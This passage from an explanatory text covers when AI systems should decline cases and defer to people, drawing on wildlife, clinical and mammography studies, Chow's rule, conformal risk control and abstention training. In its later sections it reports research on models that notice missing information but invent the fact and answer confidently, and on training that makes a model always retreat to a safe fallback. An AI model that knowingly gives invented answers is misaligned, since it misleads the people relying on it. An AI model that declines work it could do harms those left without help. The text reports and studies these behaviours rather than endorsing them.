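However, AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the drop. Either cause would make the doctors a worse fallback, but the remedy would be practice without AI if they had lost skill, or more staff if they were overworked. The researchers also told The Hospitalist that they were surprised by the largest falls being at the centres that had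 started with the highest detection rates. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre's rate tends to fall back after an unusually good spell. The doctors had also been working with AI on the same kind of examination, rather than handing part of the job over entirely. I would treat the result as a good reason to keep measuring the fallback's error rate, but as weak evidence of how far it will rise.

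### Telling people that the model declined

Knowing that a model has declined a case can also immediately change how people decide it. Researchers usually estimate *h* from old records of people working alone, and so assume that this knowledge has no effect.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on the task of deciding whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. In the historical data used to build the system, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The system used the model's answer for most photographs and deferred about 1% to people. The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 of the deferred photographs.

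With no information about the model, the participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had picked these 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Over all the declined photographs, the model was right 57.7% of the time. Reweighted to match that mix, the participants' accuracy is about 60%, so handing these photographs to this group of people would have gained very little. The original Serengeti volunteers may have been better. But people and the model tended to fail on the same images, and an organisation that used the 96% figure for *h* would have expected a large improvement.

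Telling participants that the model had declined, without revealing its guess, raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Revealing the guess lowered accuracy overall. When participants saw only the guess and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. These results favor telling people that the model declined and hiding its guess, although Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for every dataset and use.

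A medical experiment gave a less encouraging result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real patients. Such patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination of these. Each condition has its own treatment, and the AI made a separate prediction for each. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the AI withheld all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

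The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction. A missed treatment is one that the patient needed but did not get.

| | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions raised accuracy by 5 points. If clinicians had behaved as though there were no AI, accuracy would have risen by 12 points, from 50% to 62%. The actual improvement came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments, while missed treatments were as common as with bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients, so a count that weights errors by severity could show a smaller benefit, or none.

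One possible explanation is that clinicians took the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a hint that the patient did not have it, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it meant no such thing. The AI also still showed predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention away from the missing one. The wildlife experiment, by contrast, had only one question per photograph. Handing over a whole case may therefore be safer than handing over one question within it, but no direct comparison has shown this.

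The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed. Among clinicians who had already used an AI decision tool at work, missed treatments rose by 2 points, compared with 13 among the rest. Experience or training might solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare such groups.

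### Dividing cases by machine confidence

Breast screening provides the main evidence that dividing work between AI and people can go well. In 2022, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed "decision referral" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The AI handles the mammograms it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. According to Hospital Healthcare Europe, the AI could have handled 60.7% of the scans alone, and the combination detected 89.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 93.8% of healthy women. Both rates were better than the radiologist's own.

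A year later, Google DeepMind (2023) published CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which learns when to rely on an AI's answer and when to defer to clinicians because theirs is more reliable. In effect, it compares *e* with *h* at each level of the AI's confidence, which is better than assuming that a person should take every uncertain case. CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, compared with the usual practice in a British screening programme, where two people read each scan.

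Both results came from existing records. The radiologists had read those scans as part of a normal workload, without knowing that an AI might later take the easy ones. Their error rate therefore could not change in response to the new division of work, which is the change that Bainbridge worried about and that Jabbour and colleagues found.

Later work also found that the same mammograms are difficult for people and machines. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations her team's AI was uncertain about. The team's method still reduced the radiologists' workload by 38%, without changing cancer detection or how many women they called back for more tests. So a division of labour can be worthwhile without reducing errors, if it frees people's time for something useful.

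The strongest evidence on total harm is a Swedish randomised trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every scan. The AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI examined every scan, assigned those it rated as riskier to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

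The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. This is a good measure of total harm because it includes cancers missed at screening, whoever read the scan. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, according to HealthDay (2026), or roughly 82 and 93 women. The trial tested whether screening with AI was worse by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. The lower number with AI could easily be due to chance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

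The trial shows that concentrating human attention on the riskier scans can work in a real screening programme, with radiologists who know about the AI. This approach reduced their reading workload without increasing interval cancers. But the trial did not test an exclusion. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, and the AI also helped with the scans that went to two readers, so the AI was not excluded from any category of work. The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone on every scan, which is the baseline an exclusion would have to improve on. Because the AI both sorted the scans and supported detection, the results cannot show how much each contributed.

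### Testing an exclusion directly

An organisation can run a smaller trial of its own by randomly assigning half of its high-risk jobs to the AI system and the other half to staff, as the exclusion would require. It then has to count the harm from each job under the group the job was assigned to, regardless of who did it. The exclusion's results therefore include any harm from jobs that the AI system did anyway, jobs that were delayed and jobs that nobody did.

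Such a trial can be small if it covers only the subtask in question. In the worked example, about 250 jobs in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 12% and 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. A 30% leak narrows the difference and raises the number to about 560. Comparing errors across all the assistant's work would take about 20,000 jobs in each group, because the overall rate falls only from 1.8% to 1.45%.

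The smaller trial does not measure any effect on the staff's other work, and it will probably end before their skills have had time to fade. An organisation should therefore also record the staff's error rates on that work, starting before the exclusion begins and continuing long afterwards.

Random assignment is hard to defend when a single error could kill someone. The organisation can instead run the AI system on the same jobs as people, who make the decisions without seeing its answers, and then check both sets of answers against the correct ones. This gives *e* and *h* for the same jobs without exposing anyone to the AI system's errors. The organisation can measure the leak rate and the amount of abandoned work only after the exclusion takes effect.

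## Setting the point at which a model declines a case

An organisation can write down a category exclusion in advance, but a case exclusion needs a rule that software can apply to each case as it arrives. Under one such rule, selective prediction, the system scores its confidence in an answer and declines the case if the score falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. How well this works depends mostly on the quality of the score.

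### Trading coverage for accuracy

Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of cases answered). If right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, it also lowers selective risk (the error rate among the answered cases). The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) coined the term "risk-coverage trade-off" in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

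Suppose an assistant has answered 1,000 billing questions and staff have checked every answer. The 700 answers with the highest confidence scores contain 7 errors, the next 200 contain 13, and the last 100 contain 30. Each error costs the company $50, and passing a question to a person costs $2. These invented figures give three points on a curve:

| Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Cost of errors | Cost of referrals | Total cost |
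|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5% | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| 90% | 20 | 2.2% | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |
| 70% | 7 | 1% | $350 | $600 | $950 |

With a perfect score, which would rank every wrong answer below every right one, the assistant could reach a selective risk of 1% by declining about 40 questions, all of which it would have got wrong. It has to decline 300 with the score in the example. In general, a system with an overall error rate μ must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its cases to reach a lower target rate α (Kotte, 2026, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*). In one of Kotte's tests, five small language models got about 80% of a set of factual questions wrong on average. A system with that error rate would have to decline at least 78% of the questions to reach a 10% error rate, even with a perfect score.

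In practice, two scores can leave the same model with very different error rates. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for an image classifier at 60% coverage. The error rate was 10% using the classifier's highest output probability, but more than 20% using a score based on how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off.

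### Chow's rule

Chow worked out where to put the threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer to a case is wrong, *L* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a referral. Answering costs *pL* on average and declining costs *r*, so the model should decline when

*pL* > *r*, or *p* > *r*/*L*.

For the billing assistant, *r*/*L* is 2/50, or 4%. The most confident 700 answers have an error rate of 1%, so the assistant should give them. The next 200 have an error rate of 6.5% and the last 100 have 30%, so it should decline both groups. The rule therefore picks 70% coverage, which is also the cheapest row in the table. (Some of the middle 200 questions may individually fall below 4%, and a finer breakdown would let the assistant answer those too.)

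Comparing the 4% with the selective risk is an easy way to misapply the rule. At 90% coverage the selective risk is only 2.2%, but that is an average, and the answered questions include 200 that cost more to answer than to refer. Stopping at 90% coverage would cost the company an extra $250.

Many organisations cannot quantify the loss from a referral. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. These organisations can instead set a target error rate and have the model answer as many cases as the target allows, or fix the share of cases it answers and minimise errors. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that these two approaches and the one that assigns a loss to referrals all lead to the same kind of rule, which declines a case when the expected loss from answering it exceeds a threshold.

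A target error rate still implies a cost per referral. If the billing company aims for an error rate of 2.5%, it can answer 90% of questions, including the 200 with a 6.5% error rate. Answering those 200 makes sense only if a referral costs at least $3.25 (6.5% of $50). Calculating this figure helps check a target that someone picked because it sounded safe.

Chow's rule requires an accurate estimate of the chance of an error only when that chance is near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether the chance is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 4%, for example, the assistant declines whether the chance of an error is 10% or 40%.

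### When the fallback also makes mistakes

The rule so far treats a referral as a guaranteed right answer at a fixed price. If the person who takes over gets the case wrong with probability *h*, and their errors cost as much as the model's, a referral costs *r* + *hL*. The model should then decline when

*p* − *h* > *r*/*L*.

Suppose the company's staff get 3% of the middle 200 questions wrong and 20% of the last 100. For the middle group, *p* − *h* is 3.5%, which is below 4%, so the assistant should now answer those questions. For the last group it is 10%, so the assistant should still decline them. The best coverage rises from 70% to 90%. Total cost is $2,200 at 90% coverage, $2,250 at 70% and $2,500 with no referrals.

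If staff got 27% of the last group wrong, referring even those questions would not be worth $2 each. Cases that are hard for models are often hard for people too, as Bondi and colleagues found with the Serengeti photographs, so referring the cases on which a model is least confident may help little. Any harm from waiting, or from referred work that nobody does, raises *r*, which is a reason to have the model answer more cases.

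### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that it writes. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a confidence score with almost no extra computation. But the company needs access to the probabilities, and providers of closed models may share only some of them, as Ashby, Nguyen and Luo note in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*. They add that the probabilities are often a poor guide to accuracy after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The score also depends on wording, so a right answer with many possible phrasings may look less certain than it is.

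Software can avoid the wording problem by asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how scattered they are. This measure is called *semantic entropy*. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing their meanings takes more, but the score can be much better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares scores on three small models and three sets of factual questions. When the average log-probability determined which answers to withhold, 59% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

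Ashby and colleagues reviewed 106 studies and likewise found, contrary to their expectations, that methods without access to output probabilities tended to do better. But checking whether a model's repeated answers agree cannot reveal a mistake it makes every time.

A company can also train a verifier, a separate component that predicts whether an answer is right. One kind, a *probe*, is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. It adds very little computation per answer, but the company needs access to those activations and a set of answers labeled right or wrong.

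*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes a verifier that reads only the question and the answer. Terven and colleagues had a model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each and marked all 8,000 answers automatically against reference answers. They then trained the verifier, an add-on to the same model, to predict the marks. The baseline asked the original model whether its answer was correct and adjusted its reply using past results. Compared with the baseline on new trivia questions, averaged over two thresholds, the verifier increased coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Three training runs took less than two hours on one machine. Marking would be the main expense for most organisations, because few jobs come with reference answers.

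The verifier also adds a step after every answer. *Abstention is all you need* (2025) proposes a selector that needs less compute and accepts or rejects answers without using the language model.

The simplest score is the confidence a model gives when prompted for it. This works with any model and takes only a few extra words, but the numbers can be useless. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained a model in the usual way, rewarding only correct answers. On a sample of questions, its average stated confidence was then 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong. After they trained it to rank its right answers above its wrong ones, the averages were 89% and 52%.

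Luo and colleagues distinguish this ranking from *calibration*, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that is right on 80% of questions and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its right answers. In their experiments, a method aimed at calibration matched stated confidence to accuracy more closely, but the model trained on ranking had the better risk-coverage curve. Calibration matters if an organisation wants to put 4% directly into Chow's rule. A good ranking is enough if the organisation instead sets the threshold by checking past answers, as the billing company did.

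### Guaranteeing an error rate

The billing assistant's selective risk of 1% comes from 700 checked answers, so the true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound it with the exact binomial formula. For 7 errors in 700, the upper bound is the rate *b* at which 7 or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

∑ C(700, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)⁷⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over *j* from 0 to 7.

The solution is about 1.9%. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this figure, as long as the 700 answers come from held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to build the model or the score.

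The claim also requires the company to have fixed the threshold before looking at the results. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, its result is subject to the winner's curse, just as it would be if it picked the worst-looking of many subtasks. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes the general remedy, which is to run a statistical test for each threshold and correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% by that number.

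Geifman and El-Yaniv test few thresholds by halving the search range each time, so 1,000 cases need only ten. Testing each threshold at the 0.5% level raises the bound on the billing assistant's error rate from 1.9% to about 2.4%. With 200 thresholds, the bound would be about 3.1%. Under either correction, a company that had promised an error rate of at most 2% could no longer justify 70% coverage.

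Kotte avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order from the strictest to the loosest, each at the full 5%, and stopping at the first failure. This method can approve a threshold that is too loose only if it approves the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But the strictest thresholds leave few answers to check. Showing an error rate below 2% takes at least 149 answers without an error, so a sequence that starts at a threshold with only 20 answers would fail at once.

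These bounds can work well in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time and asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence. On new images, the classifier answered 79% of cases and got 0.9% of those wrong.

Without a bound, a threshold that meets its accuracy target on past cases can miss it on new ones. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,272 medical exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy, and tested them on another 1,273. The model trained for calibration was 81% accurate on the questions it answered in the first set and 72% accurate in the second. It answered only about 20 questions in each set. The model trained on ranking was 79% accurate in the second set, but it answered just 38 questions (3%), too few to show that its true accuracy exceeds 75%.

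### Conformal risk control

Another way to set the threshold is *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). For abstention, it counts a loss of 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 when it releases a right one or declines. Given *n* checked cases, it picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers released + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next case, whose outcome is still unknown, as an error. For the billing assistant, this gives 51/1,001 (5.1%) at full coverage, 21/1,001 (2.1%) at 90% and 8/1,001 (0.8%) at 70%. Of the three, only 70% coverage meets a target of 1%.

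The calculation is simple, but it only limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the system declines. A system that answers 10% of its cases could therefore meet a 1% target even if 10% of its answers were wrong. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the company might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too loose. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) contrasts this with COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds to control, with high probability, the error rate among accepted answers. That guarantee is more useful to an organisation that has to vouch for the answers it releases.

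Conformal risk control cannot be applied directly to selective risk, because its proof requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Selective risk can rise when a stricter threshold removes right answers and keeps wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the method can miss its target by almost any amount if the loss can increase with a stricter threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one fix, which assigns each case the worst loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but the inflated losses make the system decline more cases than it needs to.

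All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. The binomial bound requires independent cases from the same source. Conformal risk control needs *exchangeability*, a slightly weaker condition under which the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the billing company introduces a new tariff, customers will ask new kinds of questions, and the 1.9% bound won't cover those questions. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so the error rate on a rare subtask can be far higher than the bound.

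*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead has the system keep learning its threshold from partial feedback during use, so someone has to keep checking whether its answers were right.

### Learning to defer

The corrected version of Chow's rule depends on *h*, the chance that a person gets a given case wrong. The model's confidence score does not measure *h*. *Learning to defer* addresses this by training a router on past cases that record the correct answer, the model's answer and the person's answer. The router learns to send each case to the model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right, with a penalty for each referral. CoDoC, Google DeepMind's system for medical images, works on this principle.

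*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train a system to decline cases. A single-stage method trains the predictor and the router together, which lets the predictor concentrate on the cases it will keep. A two-stage method trains only the router, which suits an organisation that buys a finished model and cannot retrain it. When several people or models could take a case, the router may send nearly everything to a few of them, a problem the paper aims to solve.

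The fallback can be another AI system. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) suggests using the method to pass a language model's uncertain predictions to a more specialised model. Training data cost more when the fallback is a person, because people have to answer many cases that the system will later handle.

Most of these methods also assume that a person's error rate stays fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops that assumption, because people get tired and their judgement changes over time. Its router uses the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, so it can send fewer cases to a radiologist whose accuracy is slipping late in a shift. This requires quick feedback on whether the radiologist was right, which many workplaces do not have.

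### Training a language model to abstain

Developers can also train a language model to say "I don't know" itself, instead of having the decision to decline made outside the model. Ordinary training does little to encourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring models only on accuracy rewards guessing, since a guess is sometimes right and an admission of uncertainty earns nothing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models of the time typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the instructions set a heavy penalty for errors.

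The obvious remedy is to penalise errors during training as well. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward for answering is *q* − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only when *q* is greater than τ. This is Chow's rule again, and the billing assistant's 4% threshold corresponds to τ = 0.96.

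A model may fail to learn from a correct incentive. Terven and colleagues trained four versions of this scheme three times each, and the differences between versions were inconsistent across runs. They identify a possible obstacle in how the training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If every response attempts an answer, τ lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison gives no signal that the model should have abstained. They trained on only 504 questions, so a larger run might do better.

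Training can also make a model decline too often. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* in between for a safe fallback. They tested this in a maze where the program could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square. When *c* was 0.3 or more, standard training soon produced a program that always retreated. Once a program almost always chooses one option, it rarely tries the others, and the training signal that could change its behaviour shrinks towards zero.

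Their solution is to maximise

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a program that never succeeds stays under strong pressure to change. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this method cut the share of problems that a model got wrong from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 points. But the model then solved at most about 18% of the problems, so at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, and a careful user would also need an external check.

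*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tests whether training a model to abstain works better than adding a threshold afterwards. When two methods answer the same share of questions, one can make fewer errors either by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The paper tested TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The original models would have wrongly answered 84% of the questions on which TruthRL's models abstained, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which answers to withhold, and its advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

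This suggests training the model purely for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards. With a probe providing the score, that combination had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average. It did 5 points better on one of the three models and slightly worse on the other two. On this evidence, I would call the two approaches roughly equal in accuracy.

The external threshold is easier to adjust, however. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Arora and colleagues partly solve this by training one model at five levels of caution. The user selects a level with a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to avoid guessing. A numerical threshold still allows finer control. If the cost of a billing error fell from $50 to $25, Chow's threshold would double to 8%, and the company could start answering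 the middle 200 questions the same day without retraining.

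## Where abstention fails

A confidence threshold can catch an error only if the model's confidence in that answer is low. Wrong answers usually get lower scores on cases like those used to set the threshold. This pattern weakens when conditions change, and it can reverse for a group of people the model has learned to misread. Language models also tend to answer questions that have no good answer, partly because most tests give them no credit for declining.

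### Unfamiliar cases

The billing assistant in the previous section had an error rate of 1% on its 700 most confident answers. Suppose the company introduces a tariff that is new to the assistant, and 100 of the next 1,000 questions concern it. The assistant applies the old tariff's rules with high confidence, so it answers all 100 questions and gets 60 wrong. On the other 900 it performs as before, answering 630 and getting about 6 wrong. In total, about 66 of its 730 answers are wrong, an error rate of 9%, although the company had calculated an upper limit of 1.9%. Coverage rises only from 70% to 73%, so monitoring the share of declined questions would not reveal the problem.

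*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) studied abstention in question-answering models. Half of the test questions came from the same source as the training data, and half came from a source new to the model. The models were overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. The paper proposed adding a calibrator, a separate component that predicts the model's errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the calibrator worked better when its training included some examples from sources the model had not been trained on.

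Later tests found the same weakness in other kinds of model. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) included a cancer-detection task in which the test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. Across its experiments, the further conditions moved from the training data, the less often the cases a model declined were ones it would have got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models that analyse images of the Earth's surface, under distortions such as cloud and motion blur. As the distortion got worse, the accuracy gained by declining the least confident 10% of images shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, declining them lowered accuracy. The models' confidence was also not a usable way to detect that conditions had changed.

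Thresholds with a statistical guarantee can fail too. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested such thresholds in nine changed environments. Even with extra signals added to the confidence score, the true error rate exceeded the guaranteed maximum of 10% in 8 tests on one small language model and 3 on another. Letting the system switch to a stricter threshold, set on stand-in data for a changed environment, reduced violations of the guarantee from 14 to 12 in one setting and made no difference on the larger model.

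Making a system stricter from the start can lead it to decline questions it would have answered correctly. In an experiment in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a system whose threshold was set on hard questions declined almost every easy one, whereas with a threshold set on easy questions it answered all the easy questions with an error rate of 0.8%.

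The billing company needs checked answers about the new tariff. Until it has them, it can use a category exclusion that sends every question mentioning the tariff to staff. If the assistant drafts answers in the background and the first 149 are all correct, the company can claim an error rate below 2% on such questions. The exclusion works because the company knows when its tariffs change. A gradual change in how customers phrase their questions, or a new camera at a clinic, happens without an announcement, so the organisation also has to check some of the answers the system gives confidently.

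### Groups that lose when the average improves

A confidence threshold can fail a group of people even if conditions stay the same. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, give the example of a model that looks for fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Like the collapsed-lung model, it can learn to look for the treatment, a chest tube, instead of the condition. If a patient has fluid but hasn't been treated, the model may confidently report that there is no fluid because there is no tube. When the fluid is obvious enough to partly outweigh the missing tube, the model becomes unsure, but it is more likely to be right about these patients than about other untreated ones. The threshold removes these unsure answers, so the ones that remain for untreated patients are less accurate.

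The following invented figures show how the average can hide this.

| | Patients | Wrong with no threshold | Answered with a threshold | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients with fluid | 100 | 55 (55%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 45 (5%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 850 | 43 (5%) |

The threshold halves the overall error rate, but untreated patients who get an answer are more likely to get a wrong one than they would be without the threshold. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would miss this increase. The model also refers half of untreated patients to a doctor, compared with 11% of everyone else, so any harm from waiting falls mostly on them too.

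Jones and colleagues tested five collections of images and texts on which models were known to rely on such shortcuts. Declining the least confident cases raised average accuracy on all five. In one collection, which involved identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell steadily as the model declined more cases. In three others, including the chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The worst-served group gained consistently only in the fifth, which tested whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered half of all cases, accuracy for that group rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

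Part of any such gap could arise because the groups started with different error rates. To check this, Jones and colleagues built a baseline that made as many right and wrong predictions as the real models at each threshold, but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse than this baseline for the worst-served group. Jones and colleagues also proved that, if a group's confidence scores follow certain symmetric patterns, the model's accuracy on that group before the model declines anything determines whether declining helps or harms.

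This suggests fixing the group's accuracy first and adding the threshold afterwards. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group DRO, which evens out accuracy between groups during training. Declining then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels in the training data, and a hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it.

Such a hospital can still measure the error rate for each group among the cases the model answers, and exclude a group where the rate is high. But it cannot write an exclusion or set a separate threshold for "untreated patients with fluid", because the X-ray is meant to find out whether a patient has fluid. The narrowest exclusion it could apply beforehand would cover everyone without a chest tube, which might be most of its patients.

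### Questions that a model should not answer

A model's ignorance is only one reason to decline. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, groups the reasons by whether they lie in the query, the model or human values. A query may have no definite answer, whichever model receives it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives several examples, including an ambiguous question ("When did the war end?"), a question about material the model has not seen, and a prediction of the future. A query may also be clear but too hard for a particular model, which is the problem confidence thresholds address. Human values are the reason to decline when a model could answer but should not. Forbidden types of task belong in this group, and they require enforcement instead of a confidence score.

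Confidence scores can easily miss a flaw in the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model might assume the dog weighs 20 kilograms, do the multiplication correctly and give the same dose ten times out of ten. Its semantic entropy, which measures how much its answers vary in meaning, would then be low.

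AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Each question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, concerns events after the model's training, leaves out a necessary fact or is unclear about what the user wants. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting the background information from ordinary mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. They tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each response abstained. This judge was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

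Performance at abstaining ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training improved accuracy on answerable problems but, surprisingly, worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason increased its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

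The models often noted in their written reasoning that something was missing, but then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training is responsible, because it rewards right answers to problems that all have one. A system prompt (standing instructions from the deploying organisation) that described when to abstain helped both sorts of model, with little increase in needless abstention. Adding one takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying for any organisation.

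### Results from 2026

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, and its comparison of reasoning models used only two pairs of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six families of small and medium-sized open models and again found that reasoning training widened the gap between answering and abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than 83 people who judged similar questions. The conditions were somewhat unequal, because the people chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" after seeing examples of both, while the models wrote free answers under instructions to abstain if information was missing.

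Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. They trained four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning after the model had settled whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models still answered ordinary questions well. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from how developers train reasoning models, and changing the training can reduce it.

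More reasoning when a model is used can reduce abstention, as the training can. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found this effect in the GPT-5.4 family when it tested models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. The best model abstained in 39.0% of cases and the worst in 9.2%. Models mostly abstained when the object named in the instruction was absent, and less often when the instruction could refer to several objects.

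In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions they wrote from research on the Arctic. They gave each model two versions of every question, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included the option to abstain. A model that recognised when no answer was right would abstain far more often on the second version.

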